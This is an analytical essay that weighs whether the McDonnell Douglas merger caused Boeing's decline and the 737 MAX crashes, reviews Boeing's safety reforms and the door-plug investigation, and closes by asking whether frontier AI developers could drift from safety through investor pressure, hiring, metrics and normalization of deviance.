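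The engineers also had a more ordinary grievance about pay, because Boeing had just given its machinists a 10% bonus and extra raises tied to inflation and offered the engineers neither. KNKX's *Boeing engineers' strike in 2000 casts shadow over current talks* (2013) puts the machinists' contract first among the causes and treats discontent over the merger as background. Tension between Boeing and its engineers also predated the 1997 merger. Rieder (2000), in *SPEEA Union (Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace)*, writes that "growing strains" had led to a one-day strike in January 1993.

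The end of the strike doesn't fit the popular story either. Boeing failed to deliver three dozen aircraft, its share price fell, and two union leaders flew to California to put their case to fund managers at an investor conference. One of them, Stan Sorscher, told KNKX he believed that those investors then pressed Boeing to settle. If he is right, Wall Street sided with the engineers because the strike had become more expensive than a raise.

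Three years later Boeing's board commissioned two outside reviews of the company's ethics. According to HeraldNet's *Boeing told to beef up ethics efforts* (2003), one reviewer, a consulting firm called the Ethical Leadership Group, met more than 1,000 employees and found that they "almost universally pine for the good old days" before the merger. Writers who blame the merger like this finding, and it is valuable because Boeing paid for it and published it fifteen years before the crashes.

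The same consultants added that many employees attributed any problem to one of the other companies Boeing had absorbed, which suggests that some of the nostalgia was a habit of blaming newcomers. In Boeing's own announcement, the consultants' president, Steve Priest, rated its ethics programme "well above average". The other review, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, found no "systemic failure", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Needs Stronger Ethics Program, Report Says*. Both reviews concerned Boeing managers' use of a rival's stolen documents to win a contract for rocket launches, not the safety of aircraft. The remark in them most relevant to safety is Priest's comment that Boeing's hardest task would be getting its employees to be more candid.

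### Failures before 1997

Boeing's handling of a dangerous fault in the 737's rudder before the merger casts doubt on the idea that the merger ruined a safe company. On 3 March 1991 a United Airlines 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, could not at first determine why. On 8 September 1994 a USAir 737 rolled and dived in a similar way near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people.

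Boeing argued that the USAir pilots had probably caused the crash by holding the rudder hard over after turbulence from another aircraft startled them. In 1996 a third 737 rolled without warning near Richmond, Virginia, but its crew managed to land. Tests that year showed that a valve in the rudder's control unit could jam and push the rudder opposite to the pilot's command. In 1999 the board named this fault as the probable cause of the Pittsburgh crash, and in 2001 it reached the same finding for the Colorado Springs crash. Boeing replaced the valve and later redesigned the whole rudder control system. Refitting the fleet took until 2008.

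In both the rudder and MAX cases, a fault in one component could overpower the pilots, Boeing pointed to the pilots, and a second aircraft crashed before anyone had fixed the fault. But the rudder fault was extremely rare and took years to reproduce, whereas Boeing's own test pilot had encountered the danger of MCAS in a simulator in 2012. Still, Boeing designed and defended the rudder valve while engineers ran the company.

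Boeing had also made fatal mistakes of workmanship before the merger. In 1978 its technicians wrongly repaired the rear of the cabin on a Japan Airlines 747. Because of that repair, the plane lost most of its tail fin in 1985 and crashed, killing 520 people, the most ever in an accident involving a single aircraft.

McDonnell Douglas's safety record supports the view that it had harmful practices to pass on to Boeing. In 1972 a DC-10's cargo door blew off over Ontario, and the company agreed with the FAA on a voluntary remedy instead of a mandatory one. Two years later another DC-10 lost its cargo door and crashed near Paris, killing 346 people. But that was twenty years before Stonecipher joined the company, which engineers had also shaped.

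The old Boeing's other major failure was in its factories. In 1996 and 1997 it tried to more than double its output of airliners using the parts-numbering system and the 450 computer systems that Useem described. Parts ran short, workers installed them out of order, and in October 1997 Boeing had to stop the 737 and 747 assembly lines for about a month. It took a charge of $1.6 billion and reported its first annual loss in fifty years. The merger had taken effect only two months before the stoppage, so Boeing's own managers had made the plan that failed.

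The production breakdown weakens the claim against the merger in two ways. First, Boeing evidently imposed severe schedule pressure before anyone from McDonnell Douglas had a say in its production plans. Second, the breakdown gave supporters of financial management inside the company a strong argument, since Boeing had taken orders it could not fill and did not know what its own aircraft cost. Even Greenberg and colleagues, who do not admire Stonecipher, concede that Boeing had become "somewhat bloated" and needed to change quickly. After the losses of 1997, Boeing would probably have turned towards cost control in some form whoever was president.

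### Engineers in charge

Engineers led Boeing during both the merger and the MAX crashes, which does not fit the popular account of a company divided into engineers and accountants. Phil Condit, chief executive from 1996 to 2003, had led the 777's development and had once belonged to the engineers' union, as Braham notes. He negotiated the merger, embraced the new financial targets and moved the headquarters to Chicago. Dennis Muilenburg, who was in charge during both crashes, trained as an aerospace engineer and joined Boeing as an intern in 1985.

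One Boeing employee quoted by Greenberg and colleagues blamed the outsourcing of the 787 on Stonecipher, Condit, Jim McNerney and Alan Mulally, who ran the airliner business at the time. Mulally, too, was an engineer, and he had led the 777 program, which produced the aircraft that admirers of the old Boeing praise most.

A defender of the popular account can answer that Condit and Muilenburg had taken on the outlook of the people around them, which may well be true. But then the claim is about what a company measures and rewards, and a chief executive's degree is weak evidence of that. The claim also becomes harder to test, because its defenders can say that any engineer who makes a bad decision has stopped thinking like an engineer.

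### Other pressures on Boeing

Competition from Airbus is the most obvious rival explanation. According to *Turbulence*, as quoted in NW Labor Press, Boeing was known as an engineers' company "until the late 1980s", which puts the start of the change about ten years before the merger. By then deregulation had made American airlines much more careful about price, and Airbus was taking a growing share of the market. Boeing began responding before the merger, sending more than 1,500 executives, managers and other employees to Japan between 1993 and 1998 to study Toyota's production methods.

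Competition explains why Boeing was in a hurry in 2011, but not everything it did next. Airbus sold to the same airlines and faced the same fuel prices, yet its A320neo, which entered service a year before the MAX, has had nothing like the MAX's two crashes. The comparison is imperfect because the A320 was easier to modify, but it suggests that a company's response to competition matters as much as the competition itself.

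General Electric's management style is also a strong candidate for the cause of Boeing's decline, as Dominic Gates has argued. McNerney had been one of the candidates to succeed Jack Welch at GE, and by the time he approved the MAX, Condit, Stonecipher and Mike Sears had all left Boeing. If GE's methods did the damage, Boeing didn't need a merger to acquire them, because its board hired McNerney itself. The merger may have made that choice more likely by giving McDonnell Douglas directors a third of the board's seats in 1997, but nobody can say whom a different board would have picked.

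General Electric was part of a broader change in American business. *Why Did the New Boeing 737 Max Have Two Crashes* (Markowitz, 2021) summarises the thesis of Peter Robison's *Flying Blind* as being about corporate America since the Reagan years, when leaders like Welch put stock-market investors ahead of everyone else. *Comment Boeing est parti en vrille* (Dumez, 2022) also lists the growing power of finance over the whole economy first among the book's four explanations. It praises Robison's reporting but says a lack of rigour weakens some of his conclusions. Given this trend, investors would probably have put pressure on Boeing with or without McDonnell Douglas. But the trend cannot have been enough to cause the crashes, since it affected thousands of companies and very few had a disaster like Boeing's.

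Changes in delegated certification may be the most underrated of the rival causes. Braham reports that at the time of the 2000 strike, 416 Boeing engineers in the Seattle area had FAA authority to approve designs, and that a single aircraft might need signatures from more than 50 of them. This authority gave them power that did not depend on the company's goodwill. All but 24 joined the strike, according to the union. An insider said the company could bring in managers to rivet but "absolutely cannot bring in managers to sign FAA paper".

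In 2005 the FAA adopted a rule that let manufacturers choose and supervise such employees themselves, and Boeing began working under it in 2009. The people who reported "undue pressure" in the 2016 survey were working under that arrangement. The aviation industry had wanted the change, and so had the FAA, which was short of staff. Boeing would have received the same powers even if it had never bought McDonnell Douglas. It might have used them differently, but the change removed a check that had remained in place for more than a decade after the merger.

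### What the accident record can show

One way to judge whether the merger caused Boeing's decline is to compare aircraft that the company designed before and after 1997. The table lists some of the best-known accidents in which investigators found a fault in a Boeing design.

| Model | Entered service | Fault | Year of accident | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 | 1968 | Rudder valve | 1991, 1994 | 157 |
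| 747 | 1970 | Cargo door | 1989 | 9 |
| 747 | 1970 | Flammable vapour in a fuel tank | 1996 | 230 |
| 767 | 1982 | Thrust reverser opened in flight | 1991 | 223 |
| 737 MAX | 2017 | MCAS | 2018, 2019 | 346 |

Three of the pre-merger models had design faults that killed people. The 777, the last all-new airliner before the merger, has a much better record, although one disappeared in 2014 and nobody has established why. The 787, the first all-new airliner after the merger, carried passengers from 2011 until June 2025 without a fatal accident. Judged only by its all-new aircraft, Boeing showed no sign of a decline in those years.

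Boeing designed the MAX's predecessor, an earlier generation of the 737, before the merger but delivered the first one in December 1997 and built more than 7,000 over the next two decades. It has one of the lowest fatal accident rates of any airliner, so whatever the merger did to Boeing's factories, it did not produce a wave of crashes. Reliance on a single sensor also predated the MAX. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines 737 of the earlier generation crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine people, after one faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to cut the power and the crew noticed too late.

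None of this proves that Boeing stayed safe, because the numbers are too small. Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that a typical modern airliner has one fatal crash in every five million flights, and that the MAX had made 500,000 flights before regulators grounded it. The expected number of crashes would be 0.1, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 200. The MAX's two crashes are therefore strong evidence that something was wrong with it, and investigators soon identified the problem.

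The two MAX crashes are weak evidence about the condition of the company. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, a count of two is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average between 0.24 and 7.2, a thirtyfold range. The MAX crashes were not independent, since they had the same cause, so for judging Boeing as a designer they are closer to a single event. A count of one is compatible with averages from 0.025 to 5.6, a range of more than two hundredfold. Even a complete record of every flight would leave a small sample, because Boeing has put only three or four new designs into service since 1997.

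Accident rates are also hard to compare across decades. Flying became much safer everywhere between the 1960s and the 2010s, thanks to better engines, warning systems, training and air traffic control. A company's newer aircraft could therefore have had fewer accidents than its older ones even if its safety culture was getting worse. Older models also spend their last years with poorer airlines, which raises their accident rates for reasons that have little to do with the manufacturer.

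The 787's first fatal accident is not yet evidence for either side of the question. On 12 June 2025 an Air India 787 crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to Fortune (2025), a preliminary report found that both engines' fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff", and that one pilot had asked the other why he cut off the fuel and the other had denied doing it. The investigators did not establish why the switches moved. In August 2026 India moved partly away from one theory of the crash, according to *Indien* (2026), a report on the German aviation site aero.de with a headline ruling out a malfunction of the switches.

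In the second half of 2026, the Indian government told the country's Supreme Court that the investigation into the Air India crash was almost complete, and the court gave it two more weeks, according to the Hindustan Times' *Air India crash probe at ‘fag end’, Centre tells Supreme Court*. The captain's father is seeking an independent inquiry. Until a final report establishes a cause, citing this crash as evidence of Boeing's decline is speculation.

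### Does financial pressure make companies less safe?

Boeing has had too few accidents to answer this question on their own, so studies of many companies are useful. One of the best known, the economist Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), compared 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It found that less profitable airlines tended to have higher rates of accidents and less serious incidents, and that the relationship was clearest among the smaller airlines. A likely reason is that an airline short of money spends less on maintenance, training or experienced staff, but the data show only a correlation and do not identify what spending the airlines cut.

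*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, matched injury records that workplaces filed with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration to their parent companies' finances. Injury rates rose with a company's debt and after unexpected losses of cash, and fell after unexpected gains. The unexpected changes are the most persuasive evidence, because they make it less likely that bad management explains both the debt and the injuries.

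These two studies fit Boeing less well than they seem to, because both link danger with a shortage of money, and Boeing in the 2010s was paying tens of billions of dollars to its shareholders. Rose's evidence suggests that a manager who made a struggling company more profitable might even make it safer. Stonecipher said, roughly, that he was making Boeing more profitable after its losses in 1997.

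Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel's 2017 paper, *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, comes closer to the complaint against Boeing. It uses the same kind of injury records to compare companies that just met or barely beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. Managers who only just meet a forecast have often strained to do so. Injury and illness rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher in the companies that just met or barely beat forecasts. The difference was associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include maintenance and training.

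This is evidence from many companies that financial targets can harm people even when a business is doing well. It agrees with what Boeing's documents show about the hours cut from testing and with what Ed Pierson said about the Renton factory. But a 5% to 15% increase in workplace injuries, though a real harm, does not amount to a collapse. Caskey and Ozel also found the link to be weaker where unions were strong and at companies that did much of their business with the government. Boeing had strong unions in Seattle and was one of the Pentagon's largest contractors, so one would expect a smaller effect there than at the average company.

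Factory injuries are also very different from flaws in flight-control software. Injuries are frequent and managers see them within days, while a design fault can stay hidden for years. That difference might make it more tempting to save money on design checks, or it might mean that the two kinds of safety are largely unrelated. No study of this type compares companies run by engineers with companies run by financial managers, or examines what happens to safety after a merger.

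### How much of the claim survives

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. The merger probably sped up a change in Boeing's priorities that had already begun. It also brought in Stonecipher, who became the public face of that change and said openly what he wanted, along with directors and executives who shared his view. The employee survey, the strike and the ethics review all suggest that many employees trusted the company less afterwards, and some of them blamed the merger directly. In a later book, *Emerging from Turbulence*, Grunberg and Moore quote a technical worker with 35 years at Boeing who still blamed the merger in 2012.

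This loss of trust plausibly also weakened Boeing's safety culture, because people who feel disposable have less reason to bring bad news to their managers. But there is no comparable survey from before the alarming one in 2016, and the rudder accidents are a reason not to assume that Boeing's safety culture was once excellent.

The evidence does not establish that the merger caused the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing chose to build the MAX fourteen years after the merger. By then, it was under competitive pressure from Airbus, its chief executive had come from outside both merged companies, and the FAA had given it more control over the people who checked its work. Any of these could have pushed Boeing towards the same decisions without McDonnell Douglas. The documents much better support the narrower explanation that concern about cost, schedule and pilot training distorted particular engineering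 decisions and discouraged employees from telling the regulator what they knew. This explanation does not assume that Boeing was an ideal company before 1997, and it could apply equally well to a company that had never merged.

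## Has Boeing rebuilt its safety culture?

A company can reorganise quickly, but people's habits of reporting hazards and acting on them change slowly and are hard to observe. James Reason, a psychologist whose model of safety culture Boeing later adopted, thought a company could build such habits deliberately through sustained practical measures. He also warned that a new commitment to safety after a bad accident is often short-lived.

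### What Boeing changed after the crashes

The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) is the work of an expert panel that Congress ordered after the 737 MAX crashes. It lists Boeing's reforms year by year, drawing largely on the company's own safety reports and its settlement of a shareholder lawsuit.

In 2019 Boeing's board set up a permanent safety committee. Boeing also decided that all its engineers would report to the chief engineer, and it opened Speak Up, a portal where employees can report concerns confidentially. In 2020 the board gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives whose negligence compromised safety. In 2021 Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and separated the staff who perform delegated certification from the design engineers and business units. In 2022 it gave those staff an ombudsperson.

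The safety committee and the new reporting lines for engineers filled gaps that had come to light after the crashes.

Boeing also introduced a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding hazards, assessing their risks and checking that the remedies work. In 2009 it had told the FAA that it expected the benefits of such a system "to be small". In 2015 it promised to adopt one as part of a settlement over alleged lapses in quality and certification. The FAA accepted the system in December 2020, but in January 2024 Boeing had still not fully extended it to the 737 production line.

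Executive pay changed less. In 2022 product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus.

### The expert panel of 2024

The panel included specialists from NASA and the FAA, one of whom managed an FAA office responsible for Boeing. Between March 2023 and February 2024 it reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by the company and its unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with people from Boeing and the FAA. The Boeing interviewees worked at six sites and ranged from line workers to a board member. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

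Its central finding was a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else on safety culture. Executives described a "safety journey", but many employees did not know what the company's safety programmes were for or how they worked. The manuals were complex and kept changing. Boeing revised the main one between 2022 and 2023 with no explanation beyond the words "Major Rewrite". Boeing judged whether training had worked by counting the people who completed it, and did not test what they had learned.

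Some employees also still feared retaliation after the reforms. The manager who set their pay and decided on promotion or discipline might also investigate their safety reports, which made them hesitate to report. Many employees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their own manager. That suggests some trust between colleagues, but the panel could not verify that Boeing recorded and resolved such concerns systematically. Without systematic records, nobody may notice that several employees have reported the same hazard to different managers.

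The panel thought the new structure gave delegated staff better protection, though managers could still punish them through pay and the rankings that decide who loses work first. Some engineers with delegated authority had barely met their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The panel asked for data on whether the reforms to delegated certification were working. Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the reforms.

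Boeing's specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, set the industry's standard when they helped design the 757 and 767. The panel said that reorganisation, decentralisation, downsizing and the relocation of the headquarters had since weakened their influence. This finding supports critics of the move to Chicago, especially since the MAX's designers misjudged how pilots would react. But the panel did not say how much damage each decision had done.

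The panel's evidence has limits. It described its interview results with words like "many" and "some" rather than percentages, and it acknowledged that its methods were mainly qualitative. Boeing arranged the logistics, and some interviewees mentioned that its lawyers had briefed them first. Such a briefing would probably make people more guarded, so it is unlikely to explain the criticism. The panel could not measure how far the culture had improved since 2019 because there was no earlier study of the same kind, but it credited Boeing with improving its training each year and with a scheme in which employees taught colleagues safety principles.

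### The missing bolts

The door plug blew off the Alaska Airlines 737 MAX while the panel was finishing its work. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), shows how the reformed company handled an ordinary production problem.

On 1 September 2023 staff at Boeing's Renton factory recorded five faulty rivets beside the plug on a fuselage from Spirit AeroSystems. A Spirit contractor signed off the rivets as replaced, but a Boeing inspector found that someone had only painted over them. The dispute rose through three levels of Boeing management. On 17 September someone noted in the factory's tracking system that if the job required removing the plug, staff had to write a removal record first. That record would have prompted inspectors to check the plug after workers closed it.

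The next day, workers removed the four bolts that held the plug down and opened it, but nobody wrote the record. Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no member of the door team was on duty. A photograph sent at about 6.39 p.m. shows it shut with bolts missing. No inspector checked it, and Boeing delivered the aircraft the following month. The plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch over successive flights until it came off on 5 January 2024.

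Investigators never established who opened or closed the plug. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the board, said that Boeing had relied on "a single point of failure", a person remembering to file a record, according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*. MCAS had a similar weakness because it relied on one sensor.

Experience was also scarce. The one door worker who routinely opened plugs had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors, but he was on leave on both days. The four other team members whom investigators interviewed had each worked on these doors for less than two years, and none had ever opened a plug. A Boeing vice president said the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over ten years from nearly half to between 25% and 30%. Boeing had lost people after the crashes and during the pandemic, then hired quickly. Its head of quality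 knew of no assessment of the risks of hiring so quickly.

Many people at Boeing had reported the problem with removal records. Between January 2019 and April 2024, employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about the instruction on removing parts, though some may have come after the accident. Internal audits kept finding unauthorised removals. Boeing revised the instruction eleven times in ten years, until it ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases in which it applied. In June 2023 the company began a formal risk assessment of the subject, and had not finished it when the plug blew off.

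Reporting about removals worked reasonably well, but Boeing did not fix the problem the reports described. This differs from the failure over MCAS, where Boeing employees had kept important information from the FAA, but a company that fails to fix a known hazard still has a weak safety culture.

In a news release, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the board judged that the safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident. Its investigators had asked 15 people connected with the production line, from front-line managers to Spirit contractors, what the system was, and none could explain it.

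In the same interviews, though, most of the production staff said they were comfortable raising concerns with their managers. Several mentioned pressure to meet deadlines, but most did not consider it undue, and nobody reported having to do work beyond their abilities. However, a leader on the door team feared reprisals as the company tried to find out who had opened the plug. In June 2024 Boeing's head of quality told reporters that the "move crew", who prepare aircraft to leave the factory, had closed it. She later agreed at a public hearing that the interviews did not identify who had closed it.

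### Ortberg's changes

Kelly Ortberg, an engineer who had run the aircraft electronics maker Rockwell Collins, became chief executive in August 2024. He based himself in Seattle, near the airliner factories, although the headquarters had moved again, from Chicago to Virginia. He kept 737 production low while the factory dealt with defects and unfinished work. In December 2025 Boeing completed its purchase of most of Spirit AeroSystems, including the Wichita plant it had sold twenty years earlier.

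Homendy said in June 2025 that Ortberg had made many safety improvements but that Boeing needed to do more, OPB (2025) reported. Her judgement is useful because her agency had just spent 17 months investigating the company. But some of the improvements predate him. In June 2024 Boeing rewrote its instruction on removing parts, and it later let only employees with extra training start a removal. It had also agreed to buy Spirit before he arrived.

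One of Ortberg's early decisions could have made the culture worse. In October 2024, during a strike by machinists, he announced that Boeing would cut about 17,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. The company was losing money heavily, so it may have had little choice. But earlier layoffs had damaged employees' trust, and the loss of experienced workers had contributed to the door-plug accident.

### Better aircraft from the factory

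The evidence of improvement is strongest for production quality. *Boeing promises to work with employees to correct quality lapses* (Koenig, 2024) reports that Boeing failed 33 of the 89 aspects of production the FAA examined at Renton in early 2024. The FAA also limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after reviewing Boeing's production. Boeing had been making about 52 a month before the crashes.

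The FAA had also taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates, the last check before delivery, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue certificates for some of these aircraft again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The aircraft came from the same factories whichever of them issued the certificates, so the faults each recorded could be usefully compared. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, they would probably have recorded fewer faults in their weeks than the FAA did in its own.

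In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that eight months of data had shown "comparable production quality findings" in both sets of weeks, and it let Boeing issue all certificates for the two models from 20 July. It published no figures with the announcement. The findings are the best evidence that Boeing's own inspectors can be trusted at the end of the production line, although the inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own. The FAA also said that it would assess Boeing's safety management system and safety culture as part of its future oversight, so it was not treating the production data as proof that the culture had recovered.

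### The harder measurement

More inspectors and lower production will reduce defects even if employees are still afraid to report them, so improved factory data doesn't necessarily mean the culture has improved. A better test is whether employees report a defect when doing so would delay a delivery. That situation will become more common as production rises.

The FAA (2025) proposed the $3.1 million fine on 12 September 2025 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most were quality control failures, hundreds of them at Renton and at Spirit's factory in Wichita, and Boeing had also presented two unairworthy aircraft for certification. The FAA also found that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the delegated staff to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the delegated employee had already determined that the aircraft did not comply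 with the standards.

In response to the proposed fine, Boeing said it was continuing to strengthen its safety culture, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025). Boeing paid the fine in January 2026, but the payment was not disclosed at the time, Ryan reported that September in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (2026). The FAA imposed the largest fine the law allowed, so the amount is a poor guide to how serious the violations were.

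The incident happened after Boeing had reorganised delegated certification and appointed the ombudsperson, so those reforms had not ended schedule pressure. The FAA (2020) had already accused Boeing managers of putting undue pressure on delegated staff in South Carolina. One case cannot show how common the pressure was among more than 1,000 delegated staff, and this one is not evidence about Ortberg's tenure because it happened before he arrived.

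Counting employees' reports is not a good substitute. Suppose workers notice 1,000 hazards in a year and report 200. If they later notice 600 and report 300, the factory has become safer and the workers more open. But if they notice 1,500 and report 300, the factory has become more dangerous and the workers are no more open than before. Reports rise by half in both cases. To tell the cases apart, one would need an independent estimate of how many hazards workers don't report and a record of what managers did about the ones they do.

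Anonymous surveys can help show whether Boeing has rebuilt its safety culture. The most informative would repeat the 2016 survey of Boeing's delegated staff and compare the answers, but Boeing does not appear to have published such a comparison. The expert panel had recommended regular surveys and outside assessors. In 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Boeing needed accurate, continuing data on its safety culture and recommended an independent panel to review it, CBS News reported.

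In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production "not effective" (*FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, 2024). The audit also found that the FAA had not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system worked, the Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported.

In November 2026 the inspector general announced another review of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. It will cover a recently revised method of assessing risk, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, a report on the German aviation site airliners.de. The review concerns the regulator rather than Boeing's employees, but it matters because the best evidence of Boeing's recovery comes from FAA inspections. Under the FAA's 2023 method, the size and complexity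 of Boeing's operations were enough to put its Renton, Everett and Charleston factories in the highest risk class, so a change in their safety could not have affected the rating.

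## Should AI developers be expected to drift as Boeing did?

AI developers are at serious risk of drift, though it is not certain. One company's history cannot show what will happen to others, but researchers who study organisations have described several general ways a company can lose its purpose or its safety habits without anyone deciding that it should. Most of these apply to frontier AI developers, and some apply more strongly than they did to Boeing. However, studies of organisations that combine a public mission with commercial income find that many keep the mission.

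### Whoever supplies the money

An organisation that cannot fund itself has to satisfy its funders. Investors seldom need to give orders, because managers who will need more money next year notice what investors do and don't ask about, and learn which answers please them. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warned in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a merger, or new investors who care more about profits, could gradually shift an AI company's focus away from safety.

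Investors sometimes have a more direct influence. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) cites a New York Times report that the money investors put into OpenAI in the autumn of 2024 would turn into debt unless the company restructured as a for-profit business within two years. These investors asked OpenAI to change the legal form it had chosen to protect its mission, though nobody has suggested that they asked for weaker safety checks.

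Having plenty of money does not fully protect an organisation from mission drift. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) argues that organisations are most likely to change their core business, meaning whom they serve and what they offer, when they have either very little money to spare or a great deal. Those with very little do it to please their funders, while those with a great deal do it because nobody stops managers from pursuing pet projects. The paper's example of the latter is America Online, which used its soaring share price to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. Organisations in the middle tend to change only minor things. The paper illustrates this theory with examples but does not test it on data.

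AI developers hold enormous sums, but the money comes from outsiders, much of it is already promised to suppliers of chips and data centres, and they will need more. Boeing in the 2010s had cash to return to shareholders, so they influenced it through its share price, not because it needed their money. An AI developer that must raise money again soon is more exposed to investor pressure than Boeing was. It is less exposed while investors compete to buy its shares, because it can refuse terms it dislikes.

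### Hiring

Founders pass on their purpose most easily when they know all their staff. According to an article on hybrid organisations in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, founders have less direct influence on new staff as an organisation grows. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI developer has 200 staff and 80% of them are "mission-first", meaning they would put the mission ahead of the company's growth if the two conflicted. If the company grows to 5,400 staff, only 30% of its recruits are mission-first, and nobody leaves, the mission-first share falls to about 32%.

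| | Staff | Mission-first staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Recruits | 5,200 | 1,560 | 30% |
| Whole company | 5,400 | 1,720 | 32% |

Mission-first staff lose their majority early, once the company has more than 500 people. By the end, the original group is less than 4% of the workforce, so it hardly affects the overall mission-first share. If all 160 of its mission-first members resigned, that share would only fall from 32% to 30%. Their departure could still do a lot of damage, because early employees tend to hold senior posts and remember why the rules exist.

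The recruits matter far more to the total. If 60% of them were mission-first, the share would be 61%. Training could also make a large difference. If the company persuaded a quarter of the recruits who had joined for other reasons to put the mission first, the share would rise from 32% to 49%.

No AI developer publishes figures like these, and the example simplifies people's motives. An engineer who took the job for the salary may still report every fault she finds, and a colleague devoted to the mission may believe that winning the race serves it. A company can also teach the habits of a safety culture to people who do not share its founders' beliefs, but one that grows 27-fold in a few years has few experienced people to do the teaching.

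### Targets that anyone can count

A large company also needs numbers to manage its work. It can measure revenue, users and scores on capability tests, but a mission such as benefiting all of humanity has no unit of measurement. When a manager divides staff and computing power between teams, a team that can show a rising number can more easily argue for a larger share. Boeing's scorecard for investors consisted of such numbers.

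*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI. The company's charter defines artificial general intelligence as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which is hard to verify. According to leaked documents, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test that required the technology to generate $100 billion in profits. The test had a narrow purpose. Microsoft's rights did not extend to artificial general intelligence, so the two companies needed to know when they had reached it. There is no evidence that researchers at OpenAI worked towards the profit target, but the case shows how easily a vague goal becomes a financial one when a contract requires something measurable.

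Companies can measure safety too, for instance by counting how many dangerous requests a model refuses. These measures help safety staff compete for attention, but a team can learn to score well on them without making the model much less dangerous.

### How safety margins disappear

Investors, recruits and targets may change a company's goals. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how a company can become dangerous even if its goals stay the same. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured everyday work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes broke, its staff have more work than they can bear, or the work is no longer safe. Managers move away from the first boundary by demanding savings, and workers move away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both push the work towards the safety boundary. People feel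 costs and workload every day, but they often discover where the safety boundary was only after crossing it.

Extra layers of protection can hide this migration. If one of several checks stops working, the others still catch most faults, so nothing seems to have changed. Rasmussen thought that disasters such as the chemical leak at Bhopal and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge came from this sort of gradual migration under competitive pressure, rather than from unrelated mistakes that happened to coincide.

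At an AI developer, going broke would mean losing customers and capital to competitors, and too much work would mean too little time to test a model before its release date. The main difficulty is the safety boundary, because nobody knows how capable a model must be, or how lightly tested, before it endangers the public. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, know the load at which a wing breaks because they have tested wings until they broke. Rasmussen's account therefore fits AI developers at least as well as it fits Boeing, and the drift it describes can happen without a shortage of money or a takeover by financial managers.

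The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, engineers studied the damage, judged it tolerable and widened their idea of what was normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and she found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules.

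*Reflections on safety*, an opinion piece by a former spacecraft engineer on the OECD's AI policy site, puts more weight on schedule pressure. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay, and NASA managers objected until Thiokol's managers gave in. The piece also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident and complained that NASA had taken the success of earlier flights "as evidence of safety".

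It is a mistake to infer from a short run of safe flights that the risk is low. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and its engineers put it at 1 in 100. Challenger's last flight was the programme's twenty-fifth. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still about 79%, so those flights were little help in choosing between two estimates that differed a thousandfold. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. An AI developer that shortens its tests and sees no disaster learns just as little. If every release carried a 5% chance of serious harm, there would still be about a 60% chance that ten releases in a row caused none.

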